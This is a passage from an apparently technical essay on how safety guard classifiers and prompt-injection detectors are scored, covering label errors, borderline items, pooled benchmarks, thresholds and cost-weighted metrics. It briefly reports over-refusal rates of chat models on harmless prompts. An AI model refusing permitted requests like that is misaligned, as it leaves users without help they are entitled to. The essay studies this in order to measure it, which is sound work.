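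The best model tested, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. That fell to 35.3% when rules could override one another, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. These scores understate how well the model would do in a product that only needs to allow or block. The policies average about 21 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in only about 53% of cases. The declines are still good evidence that exceptions and unfamiliar terms cause mistakes.

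It takes less work to record how severe each item is and set a different cutoff for each policy. Ding and colleagues did this in FlexBench, a test set with five severity levels from benign to extreme. Strict enforcement allows only benign items, moderate enforcement also allows the low level, and loose enforcement allows everything up to the moderate level. A language model proposed each label and people checked it, which raised the pace from about 25 to 90 items an hour. But the annotators saw the proposals first, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves.

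Changing the policy also changes the share of items that count as harmful. Half of FlexBench's items are benign and the rest are split evenly among four other levels, so 50% of the items are harmful under strict enforcement but 25% under loose enforcement. A guard with a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 under both policies would see its F1 fall from 0.90 to 0.82. Ding and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% between the strict and loose settings, and they treat this as a sign that the guard adapts poorly to changes in strictness. Nearly half of that drop could come from the change in mix. Reporting recall and FPR for each policy would separate the two effects.

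### How much reported error is label error

Some of a guard's recorded mistakes are caused by wrong labels. HaloGuard's developers checked each of 1,420 failures from two rounds of their own English benchmark runs against their "constitution", the written policy behind the guard.

| Verdict on the failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| The guard was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
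| Controversial | 41 | 2.9% |

Wrong labels accounted for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. Together with the totals, these shares imply that the developers reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. After they corrected the labels, the smaller guard's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953. Its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its false positive rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%.

Some of the corrections are convincing. The benchmarks had labeled "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. The developers also relabeled a Spanish query about "stalking" photos on Facebook as safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a different policy could reasonably treat it as harassment. If many of the 731 are like this query, the benchmarks contain fewer wrong labels and more borderline items than the table suggests.

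HaloGuard's developers have an interest in the outcome of the review, since every label they overturn improves their guard's score. They also used the same constitution to generate the guard's training data and to judge its failures, so reviewers would tend to side with a guard that had learned it well. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine, incorporation bias, in which the test being evaluated helps set the standard used to judge it. The developers do not say who reviewed the failures or whether the reviewers could see the guard's verdict.

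Reviewing only a guard's failures can skew its scores even if the reviewers make every decision correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items labeled harmful and 1,000 labeled harmless, and a guard misses 95 of the first group and wrongly flags 43 of the second. Reviewers find that 70 of the misses are really harmless. The miss rate falls to 25 / 930, or 2.7%, and the FPR to 43 / 1,070, or 4.0%. But if 40 of the 905 harmful-labeled items that the guard flagged are also harmless, they are false alarms that nobody reviewed. Counting them raises the FPR to 83 / 1,110, or 7.5%.

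HaloGuard's developers call their corrected figures conservative because they reviewed only part of the failures, 63% of the false alarms and 74% of the misses in the latest round. The figures may still be too favourable, because a review limited to failures can only remove errors from a guard's record. Medical researchers call a similar procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect reference standards, reports that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The corrected F1 also can't be compared with other guards' published scores, since those guards may have lost points on the same wrong labels.

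Blind adjudication would make the result much more credible. Testers would mix the failures with a random sample of items where the guard and the benchmark agreed, then hide the original label and the guard's verdict. Reviewers who don't work for the developer would label each item under a published policy. Testers would then weight the results by how many items each sample represents, and could rescore every guard on the corrected labels.

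The results from *PolicyShiftGuard* suggest that hiding the labels lowers agreement with them. Reviewers who saw the labels accepted 95% as reasonable, while people who answered without seeing them matched 88% of the labels in one part of the benchmark and 90% in the other. Carelessness may explain some of that gap, but it is also consistent with people accepting labels they wouldn't have chosen.

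Developers can publish their corrections without replacing the original score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, reports what further testing found about the disputed samples but leaves those findings out of the main accuracy figures. HaloGuard's developers would have followed that practice if they had led with 0.909 and given 0.953 as a supplementary result. They do report both figures, so readers can still tell the original score from the corrected one.

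### What situational-safety labels measure

An item can also be labelled correctly and still fail to test what it was meant to test. This matters most when the label depends on context. Barrios and Barrios audited six benchmarks in which the safety of a request depends on the situation, usually shown in an image. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The request is safe if the user is above a rail yard and unsafe if they are on the track.

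In the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark, a rule that ignored the scene and called every image longer than 640 pixels unsafe matched 82.3% of the labels. Of the seven commercial models in the audit, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. The safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where the files were larger. On 88 pairs of images with matching sizes, the rule's score fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%.

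The design of other benchmarks revealed the correct answer. In HoliSafe, the two cases in a pair share an image, so they differ only in the wording of the request. Seven of 14 open models ranked the HoliSafe cases better without the image than with it. When Barrios and Barrios looked only at pairs of simulated household scenes with identical requests, all 14 models performed close to chance.

One annotator checked only 20 of MSSBench's labels, so the audit gives little indication of how many are wrong. Its lesson for guard tests is to run the guard with the context removed. If the guard still classifies the items correctly, the test isn't measuring how it uses context. If a tester added "this is my own laptop" to every harmless password question and to none of the harmful ones, a guard that believes anyone who claims ownership would get a perfect score.

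### How many borderline items to include

Borderline items should make up none of the headline score unless the testers have a written policy that settles their labels. Even a small share can outweigh a real difference between guards. Suppose guard A's accuracy on clear items is higher than guard B's by d, but B flags more of the borderline items, by a difference in flag rate of g. If testers label all of those items harmful, B takes the lead once the borderline share of the suite exceeds:

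d / (d + g)

If the lead is 2 points and the flag rates differ by 60 points, that share is 3.2%, about half the share in the example suite.

The number of borderline items to collect depends on how precisely the testers want to measure the flag rate. With 300 items and a flag rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. If the team divides the items equally among unclear policy, missing context and disagreement between annotators, the margin for each group is about 8 points. Three hundred items are enough to distinguish the strict version from the lenient one, but a team comparing two similar guards would need more. A test built to study strictness can reasonably include a much larger share of borderline items, as in FlexBench, where a quarter of the items change label between strict and loose enforcement.

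The main objection to reporting borderline items separately is that people will read only the headline score and overlook the borderline messages that users do send. In the earlier forecast, the guard raised 2,110 flags in 200,000 messages. If there were another 2,000 borderline messages, the strict version would flag 1,600 of them and the lenient version 400. Both versions have an F1 of 0.856, so a company that looked only at that score would not expect one to interrupt users so much more often than the other.

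Including the disputed items in the headline score wouldn't solve this, because the score would then depend on labels that the company might reject. Artificial Analysis takes the same view and leaves areas of judgment out of its Safety Index. It would be better to publish the flag rate on borderline items beside the headline score, along with the F1 when all of them are labelled harmful and when all are labelled harmless. For the strict version, these F1 scores are 0.862 and 0.774. Labelling the items one by one could put its score anywhere from 0.76 to 0.88.

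A buyer with a written policy can also relabel the borderline items that the policy settles. The wine question should count toward recall for the homework helper, where it becomes harmful, and toward the FPR for the restaurant, where it becomes harmless.

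## Combining the results into a headline score

Once a team has measured its guard on each kind of item, it has to combine those rates into the one figure that most readers will see. For the guard in the example suite of 5,000 items, common ways of combining them give scores from 0.70 to 0.931.

If we leave out the borderline items, that guard catches 95% of plain harmful items and 70% of attack items, and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary benign items and 15% of hard benign ones. Suppose the team also tries a lower threshold, at which the guard catches 98% of plain harmful items and 85% of attack items, but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary benign items and 30% of hard benign ones.

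| Rule | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all items pooled | 0.931 | 0.931 | What share of this suite does the guard classify correctly? |
| F1, all items pooled | 0.856 | 0.870 | How well do its flags match the harmful labels when 25.5% of items are harmful? |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.889 | 0.922 | How often is it right if the two classes count equally? |
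| Harmonic mean of recall and specificity | 0.881 | 0.922 | The same, with a penalty if one rate is much lower |
| Plain average over the four strata | 0.874 | 0.878 | How often is it right if each kind of item counts equally? |
| Lowest stratum | 0.70 | 0.70 | How often is it right on the kind it handles worst? |

The lower threshold catches 120 more harmful items and wrongly flags 120 more harmless ones, so accuracy is the same. The lowest stratum score is also 0.70 at both thresholds, but it comes from attack items at the original threshold and hard benign items at the lower one. The other four scores are higher at the lower threshold, so no score in the table favors the original threshold.

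In 200,000 messages of the team's expected traffic, however, the lower threshold would cut misses from 175 to 85 but raise false alarms from 1,285 to 4,540. That is about 36 extra false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which none of these scores takes into account.

### Expected cost

Expected cost does take it into account. The team estimates the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, then multiplies each by how often it happens:

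Expected cost per message = π × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Here π, recall and FPR must be the values for the traffic, not the test suite. Only the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm affects the ranking, so the team can express the total cost as a number of false alarms. The table gives this total for 200,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful.

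| One miss costs as much as | Block nothing | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | **1,000** | 1,460 | 4,625 | 199,000 |
| 10 false alarms | 10,000 | **3,035** | 5,390 | 199,000 |
| 100 false alarms | 100,000 | 18,785 | **13,040** | 199,000 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 10,000,000 | 1,751,285 | 854,540 | **199,000** |

Which of the four options is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Blocking nothing is best if a miss is less than about 1.6 times as bad. The original threshold is best between about 1.6 and 36 times, the lower threshold is best between about 36 and 2,300 times, and blocking everything is best if the ratio is higher still.

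The team can choose between the two thresholds without knowing exactly how bad a miss is. It only has to decide whether a miss is worse than 36 false alarms. The usual objection is that nobody knows how bad a miss is, since some do no harm because the main model refuses anyway, while others could be disastrous. But a rough range may be enough. If the team estimates that a miss is as bad as 5 to 20 false alarms, the original threshold is better across the whole range. If the range is 10 to 200, the formula can't settle the choice, and the team knows it needs a better estimate of how bad a miss is.

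A single penalty for all misses is too crude when the harms differ greatly. The team can give each category of harm its own penalty, or set a separate limit on misses in the most severe categories.

### The price of a miss in other scores

Testers who avoid setting a cost ratio still use one, because every combined score trades misses against false alarms at some rate. As with the two judges compared earlier, accuracy prices a miss at one false alarm, and balanced accuracy prices it at the number of harmless items per harmful item, which is 2.9 in the example suite. For small changes in F1, one miss counts as much as this many false alarms:

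2 / F1 − 1

That is 1.3 for the example guard and 3 for a guard with an F1 of 0.5, so F1 applies a different trade-off to each guard, even on the same test.

Each metric would accept many more false alarms per extra harmful message caught in the expected traffic, where only 0.5% of messages are harmful, than on the suite, where 25.5% are. If the guard's overall recall and FPR on the suite carried over, a team that chose its threshold by accuracy would accept 68 extra false alarms to catch one more harmful message. A team using F1 would accept about 91, and a team using balanced accuracy would accept 199.

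A weighted mean makes the choice of weights explicit. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index for chat models that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals because it covers only harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. That reason is a better basis for a weight than the number of items that happened to be available.

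The effect depends on the size of the weight and the type of mean used. Suppose a developer copied the design for a guard, using an ordinary average with two-thirds of the weight on recall. A guard that blocked everything would score 67%. That is below a good guard's score, but above the 65% of a guard that catches 60% of harmful items and passes 75% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of items were harmful, the same weights would make one miss count as much as 398 false alarms. That ratio may be right for child abuse material, but it would be far too high for profanity.

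### Pooling items from several sources

Pooling all items into one score gives the largest source the most influence. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of malicious instructions, both planted and typed in, on 47,611 items from four benchmarks. Attacks make up 88.2% of the items, and 36,075 of the 41,981 attacks come from one benchmark, BIPIA. Almost all the harmless items, 5,488 of 5,630, come from another, PIDS-Bench.

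The table shows the pooled results for Jev (a commercial model that returns probabilities for automated decisions), two versions of Prompt Guard 2, and GPT-5.5 acting as a judge.

| Detector | AUPRC | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Harmless items flagged at 0.5 | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.977 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Jev | 0.973 | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.920 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
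| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.908 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% |

Jev has an AUPRC of 0.973 but misses almost two-thirds of attacks at its default threshold. Both can be true because AUPRC averages over all thresholds, and a detector that assigned scores at random would get about 0.88 on this mix. The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 has an AUPRC of 0.920, but at its default threshold it flags a smaller share of attacks (6.8%) than of harmless items (10.0%).

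F1 would be no better as a headline score here, because a detector that flagged everything would score 0.94. The published rates imply an F1 of about 0.90 for GPT-5.5 and 0.52 for Jev.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of attacks, but pooling still affects it. AUROC compares every attack with every harmless item, and in this pool about 84% of those pairs consist of a BIPIA attack and a harmless *PIDS-Bench* prompt. BIPIA's attacks are hidden in outside material such as emails, so a detector could gain or lose on most pairs by reacting to the type of document instead of the attack. Computing AUROC separately for each source would avoid this, but each source would need enough items of both kinds, and BIPIA has only 53 harmless ones.

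Lan and colleagues warn that the pooled figures describe this particular mixture and aren't a general ranking. They also report results by source.

Their cost calculation shows that expected cost has the same weakness when it uses the test's own mix of items. They let each detector send its uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for a second opinion, and assign a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a second opinion. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system built on the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 has to send 91.9% of items to GPT-5.5, and it blocks 40.6% of harmless items. Its cost per item is 1.39, of which misses account for 0.88, second opinions for 0.46 and false alarms for only 0.05.

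Blocking everything without a second opinion would cost 0.12 per item, less than a tenth as much, because only 11.8% of the items are harmless. If attacks made up 0.5% of traffic, the same policy would cost 0.995 per item. Lan and colleagues call their prices illustrative and advise against applying the cost results to real deployments.

### Equal weight for each dataset

Averaging the scores of several datasets prevents the largest one from dominating. For this reason, Artificial Analysis, which compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, averages F1 equally over WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). If it pooled the prompts, ToxicChat would make up 70% of the total and XSTest 6%. With equal weights, each XSTest prompt has about 11 times the influence of a ToxicChat prompt.

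But when F1 scores are averaged with equal weights, the same improvement can raise the average more on one set than on another. Take a guard with a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on every set. If its developer halves the FPR on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, F1 there rises from 0.56 to 0.70 and the three-set average rises by 4.8 points. XSTest is included to reveal over-blocking of harmless prompts that look harmful, yet halving the FPR there raises the average by only 0.9 points, about a fifth as much. Averaging balanced accuracy instead would make the two improvements count equally.

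Artificial Analysis also reports average recall and specificity, because F1 doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. A buyer can therefore undo at least part of the effect.

A comparison of guards for model responses shows how much the choice of average can matter. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a small guard that checks a response word by word as the main model writes it. The paper averages F1 over six benchmarks, whose share of unsafe responses ranges from 16.7% to 57.4%. The table compares this guard with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which is about ten times its size.

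| Benchmark | Responses | Unsafe | HaloGuard 2.0 F1 | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 83.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest responses | 446 | 17.5% | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 96.4 | 87.2 |
| **Equal weight per benchmark** | | | **83.6** | **83.6** |
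| Weighted by number of responses | | | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Equal weight, without SafeRLHF | | | 84.0 | 86.2 |

The published averages, 83.63 and 83.57, are practically tied. HaloGuard 2.0 would lead by 3.5 points if the benchmarks were weighted by size, and it would trail by 2 points if SafeRLHF were left out. Qwen3Guard is ahead on four of the six benchmarks. A buyer whose traffic resembles one of these benchmarks would learn more from the scores on that benchmark than from any of the averages.

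### One threshold for all datasets

If testers choose a different threshold for each dataset, the average can also describe a guard that nobody could use. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flags 27.0% of the safe responses in Aegis 2.0 and misses only 7.9% of the unsafe ones, so a stricter condition for flagging might help there. On WildGuardTest it wrongly flags 4.9% and misses 30.1%, so a looser condition might help. Lenin and colleagues found that adjusting the thresholds for each benchmark raises the average F1 by about three points. They use one rule throughout, because messages in real use don't come labelled with the benchmark they resemble. The Qwen Team gets a similar unearned gain by counting the better of two modes on each test set.

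Lenin and colleagues chose their single rule on the same benchmarks they used to test it. To check how much this had raised the score, they picked the rule using half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half. Average F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3, which is good evidence that the choice of thresholds did little to inflate the result.

The check doesn't cover the training data, though. The developers collected the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks and used them as starting points for new training examples. They blocked exact copies and screened for near-copies, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of response that these benchmarks contain. Its rivals may not have had the same advantage, which matters because the lead is only 0.06 points.

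### Harmonic and geometric means

A guard that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0. The ordinary average of the two is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0. The leaderboard of HiveTrace, which also develops guards, uses this property at successive levels:

Dataset score = 2 × recall × specificity / (recall + specificity)

Group score = harmonic mean of the scores of related datasets

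Final score = geometric mean of the group scores

The dataset score has an advantage over F1 because it doesn't change with the share of harmful items. Using the harmonic mean matters most when recall and specificity are far apart. A guard with a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99 has a harmonic mean of 0.66 and a balanced accuracy of 0.745. For the example guard, the two scores differ by less than a point.

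The geometric mean of 19 group scores is the 19th root of their product, so doubling any one score has the same effect on the result. Raising the worst score from 0.10 to 0.20 helps as much as raising another from 0.45 to 0.90. HiveTrace chose the geometric mean so that a good result on one topic can't hide a failure on another. But the group with the lowest scores can decide the ranking, even if those scores are the least reliable.

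This happens in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), which presents a small guard for Russian and English and ranks 35 guards with the same formula. On one group, the toxicity benchmark RTP-LX, the top guards score between 0.11 and 0.44. The table recomputes the totals for seven guards from their published group scores, as an ordinary average and as the geometric mean without RTP-LX.

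| Guard | Published score | Ordinary average | Without RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.764 | 0.810 | 0.834 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.755 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.778 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.726 | 0.790 | 0.807 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.720 | 0.769 | 0.790 |

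Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B moves from sixth to second of the seven guards under either change, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro drops from third to sixth. These shifts are a point in favor of the geometric mean only if RTP-LX measures something users care about, and that is uncertain because the median guard wrongly flags 90.5% of its harmless Russian responses. When most guards fail that badly, testers should check whether the labels match the policy before giving the group so much influence.

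The group also has very little data in places, with only 26 harmless items in its English response set. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 25 of them, catches 95% of the harmful ones, and scores 0.5 on the other three RTP-LX sets. If it passed one more harmless response, its final score would rise by about 2%. A rise from 0.742 to 0.758, for example, would move it from fourth place to second in the published ranking. HiveTrace says that its scores come without confidence intervals or sample sizes, and that small differences may not be significant.

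Missing results also need care, because a single zero makes the product zero. Oblakov and colleagues had no score for the guard WildGuard on one of the four sets in a group, so they averaged the other three. Counting the missing score as zero would have ranked WildGuard last of 35.

The headline score depends on the choice of groups as well as the formula. Three of the 19 groups are internal sets that HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers wrote and used while building it. Oblakov and colleagues themselves report that it falls from third to fifth on the 16 public groups alone.

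### Datasets with only one class

Seven of those 19 groups contain no harmless items, so they contribute recall alone. A guard that blocks everything has zero specificity in the other 12, which makes its final score zero under the geometric mean. An ordinary average would give it 7/19, or 37%. Even with the geometric mean, recall counts for about twice as much as specificity when the two are similar, because recall affects all 19 groups and specificity affects only 12. This weighting results from how many attack-only datasets were available, not from a deliberate choice.

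Testers can keep the balance by combining recall over the harmful sets into one figure and specificity over the harmless sets into another, then combining the two. Attack-only and harmless-only sets would not get scores of their own.

F1 overstates recall on a set with only harmful items. Oblakov and colleagues held back 156 Russian conversations until their guard was finished. All the requests are attacks, and the guard catches 91% of them, so its recall is 0.91 but its F1 is 0.953.

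Adding harmless items to a test set can lower F1 even when the guard's verdicts on the harmful items stay the same. Among the responses in the same conversations, the guard catches 66 of the 85 harmful ones, for an F1 of 0.874 when only those are scored. It also wrongly flags 40 of the 71 safe responses, and including them lowers F1 to 0.691.

### Different quantities called F1

Two papers can report an F1 for the same guard on the same items and mean different things. Oblakov and colleagues use three versions and warn that they aren't interchangeable. "Harm-F1" is the usual F1, with unsafe as the positive class. "Macro-F1" averages that with the F1 for the safe class. "Combined-F1" uses the same formula as harm-F1, but they compute it with a different testing program. On 945 Russian responses, 61 of them harmful, the same guard gets:

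| Name | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 38 false alarms, 11 misses | 0.821 |
| Combined-F1 | 23 false alarms, 10 misses | 0.756 |
| Harm-F1 | 38 false alarms, 11 misses | 0.671 |

Macro-F1 is 15 points higher than harm-F1 because the guard's F1 on the safe class is 0.97. A guard that blocked nothing would also get 0.97 on that class, because 94% of the items are safe. The gap between harm-F1 and combined-F1 comes from only 16 verdicts that differ between the two programs. With so few harmful items, 15 extra false alarms cut precision from 0.69 to 0.57.

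Lenin and colleagues use "macro F1" in another sense, to mean the average of the unsafe-class F1 over six benchmarks. Two scores with the same name can average over different things (classes, datasets or languages), so it helps to check this before comparing them.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Testers can also set a limit on the false positive rate (FPR) and report how many harmful items the guard catches within it. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) do this for detectors of planted instructions. They argue that a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use is unsuitable for a large model provider, however well it ranks attacks overall. They record the detector's output on every item, find the threshold at which the FPR is close to the limit, and measure recall there.

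| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

Among the older detectors, PromptGuard has by far the highest AUROC, but InjecGuard catches more attacks when the false positive rate is limited to 1%. PromptGuard leads at 0.1%, and InjecGuard leads again at 0.05%. The product's needs therefore have to determine the limit, because a developer who can choose it after seeing the results can often choose one that favors their preferred detector. ProtectAI v2 catches practically no attacks at 0.1%, and it has no usable threshold that meets the 0.05% limit. This can happen when a detector gives its highest score to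 too many harmless items.

The strictest column is also the least certain because the test has only about 24,000 items. Even if all of them were harmless, a limit of 0.05% would allow only 12 false alarms. Jacob and colleagues accepted thresholds whose FPR was within a quarter of the target. They also chose the thresholds using the test items, which favors the detectors, and say they should have used separate validation data.

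Recall at a fixed FPR doesn't depend on the share of harmful items, but it does depend on which harmless items the FPR limit covers. At its original threshold, the example guard wrongly flags 2.6% of the harmless items in the suite and 0.65% of the harmless messages in the expected traffic, so it would meet a 1% limit on the traffic but not on the suite. Testers should apply the limit to the traffic mix, or set one limit for ordinary items and another for hard ones. The method also requires a score for each item, so it doesn't work with a guard that returns only a verdict.

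### One number or two rates

The argument for a single number is that two rates often fail to produce a ranking. Among the ten guards Young tested, one guard beats the other on both recall and specificity in only 11 of the 45 possible pairs. In the other 34, the choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A buyer still has to pick one guard, and a developer one version to release. If the testers publish only the rates, readers will weigh the two errors themselves, often by going with whichever rate comes first.

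Reporting two scores doesn't solve the problem if the models still have to be ranked. The FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs gives each chat model a risk score and an over-refusal score, but ranks the models by risk and puts over-refusal in parentheses. In Knight and colleagues' 2025 results, this ranking puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of o1 because its risk score is 7.6 points lower. A company that runs a help desk could reasonably prefer o1, which refused only 5.2% of the harmless prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.8%.

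The argument for reporting recall and false positive rate (FPR) separately is stronger for a published result, because readers have different traffic and weigh the two kinds of error differently. From these rates, readers can compute accuracy, F1 or expected loss for their own case, but they can't recover the rates from F1 alone. They also can't tell from a single number whether a guard errs by missing harm or by blocking too much, and the two problems have different remedies.

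Even two rates can hide variation between benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0 has an FPR of 14.3% over all its benchmarks, but its FPR on individual benchmarks ranges from 0% to 27%. Reports should therefore give the rates for each kind of item first, and base any combined figure on a stated mix of items and a stated weight for a miss relative to a false alarm. Testers who can't defend a single weight can publish the range of weights that supports their choice. For the example guard, the team could report that it catches 95% of plain harmful items and 70% of attacks. The team could add that, in the expected traffic, the guard's threshold beats both the lower threshold and no guard at all if a miss is between 1.6 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm.

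## Documenting and justifying the design

Readers can recompute a guard's score for a different mix of traffic only if they know how many items of each kind the test suite contained and how many of each the guard flagged. To judge whether those flag rates will hold elsewhere, they also need to know where the items came from, who labeled them and under what rules, which items the testers removed, and how the testers set the guard's threshold.

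### A composition record

The tables below are such a record for the example suite of 5,000 items, run with the strict version of the guard. The item and flag counts are the ones used earlier, and the other entries are invented.

| | Plain harmful | Attack | Ordinary benign | Hard benign | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff, public test sets | Staff, using seven disguises | Random sample of logs | Staff, public chat corpora | Moved from the other groups |
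| Collected | 600 | 860 | 3,170 | 720 | – |
| Near-copies removed | 40 | 120 | 150 | 40 | – |
| Moved to borderline | 60 | 40 | 20 | 180 | – |
| **Items in the suite** | **500** | **700** | **3,000** | **500** | **300** |
| Two annotators' first labels matched | 96% | 94% | 99% | 88% | 41% |
| Also in public datasets | 200 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 60 |
| Flagged | 475 | 490 | 15 | 75 | 240 |
| Passed | 25 | 210 | 2,985 | 425 | 60 |

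| Entry for the whole suite | Value |
|---|---|
| Version | Suite 1.2, with a checksum (a code that changes if anyone alters the file) |
| What the guard screened | User messages in English, before they reached the main model |
| Label rule | Harmful if version 4 of the chatbot's policy forbids an answer. Two people label each item, and a third settles disagreements or marks the item borderline. |
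| Threshold | 0.62, the lowest that flagged at most 0.5% of 2,000 other logged messages |
| Unusable answers | Count as errors; none occurred |
| Overlap with training data | None for logs and staff-written items, according to the guard's developer; unknown for the 510 public items |
| Expected traffic | 0.25% plain harmful, 0.25% attack, 98.5% ordinary benign, 1% hard benign (estimated, not measured) |

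The "flagged" and "passed" rows contain the four outcome counts for each clear stratum. Totals should also add up, unlike those in Young's table of sources.

Excluding candidates from the benign set can lower the reported false positive rate substantially. The guard wrongly flags 15% of the 500 hard benign items, but the team had moved another 180 candidates to the borderline group. If the guard flags 80% of those, as it does for borderline items overall, it flags 219 of the 680 candidates, or 32%. For a reader whose policy treats all 680 as harmless, 32% is the more relevant figure, but the reader can estimate it only if the team reports the move.

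Overlap with public data can hide a similar difference. If the guard caught 198 of the 200 public plain harmful items, it caught 277 of the other 300, so its recall on new items is 92% rather than the 95% in the record. A fuller record would give the number of items flagged separately for public and new items. If the team had kept near-copies on purpose, it would also need to report the number of distinct requests.

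### Justifying the mix

The record describes the mix but doesn't explain why it was chosen. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Whoever built the set made choices, and readers are entitled to know the reasons for them.

A good justification starts with the decision that the test is meant to inform and works towards the score. In the example it would look like this:

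| Step | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to turn the guard on for a general chatbot, and how many people to hire to review its flags |
| Population of inputs | English messages that users will send to this chatbot over the next six months |
| Strata | Plain harmful, attack, ordinary benign and hard benign, because the guard's error rates differ between them |
| Weights | The expected share of each stratum in those messages, with a range |
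| Label policy | The chatbot's own written policy |
| Metric | Misses and false alarms per 200,000 messages, and precision |

Each answer limits the ones below it. If the team were choosing a guard for 20 different customers, there would be no single population of inputs and so no single correct set of weights. The team would have to report rates for each stratum and let each customer apply its own weights. A mistake near the top also undermines the answers after it. If the team took its ordinary benign items from a coding assistant's logs, careful labels and a sensible metric wouldn't make the forecast right for a general chatbot.

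*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also tells evaluators to decide why they are running a test before they decide what to measure and how. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its example is a hiring tool, where one employer might want high recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, and another might want high precision, to filter out weak ones.

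Many safety benchmarks leave out parts of this reasoning. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 79 explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 72 documented their blind spots, such as the kinds of risk they don't cover.

#### Two justifications for the same share

Saying that the test should be "challenging and realistic" would be a weak justification for making 10% of the example suite hard benign items. That share isn't realistic, because the team expects such messages to make up only 1% of traffic, and the goal of a challenging test would justify 5% or 30% just as well.

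A stronger justification would be: "We report the false-positive rate on hard benign items separately and want to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points. We expected a rate near 15%, so we needed about 500 items. We weight these items at 1% in the traffic forecast and also show results for 3% and 10%. Their share of the suite doesn't affect any score we publish."

A reader can check the reasoning in the second version. With 250 items, the margin of error would have been 4.4 points, which misses the target, while 1,000 items would have reduced it to 2.2 points but doubled the labeling work. A reader who thinks 3 points is too coarse or 1% is too low can recalculate.

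### The sensitivity report

Since the weights are estimates, the team should show how much its conclusions depend on them. A sensitivity report recomputes the score over a range of harmful shares and a range of hard benign shares, and shows where the ranking of the options changes. The range of harmful shares follows the advice of Abbasi and colleagues.

The table does this for the example guard. The first three columns of results give precision at the original threshold, assuming half of the harmful messages are attacks. The last column compares this threshold with the lower one described earlier, assuming a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

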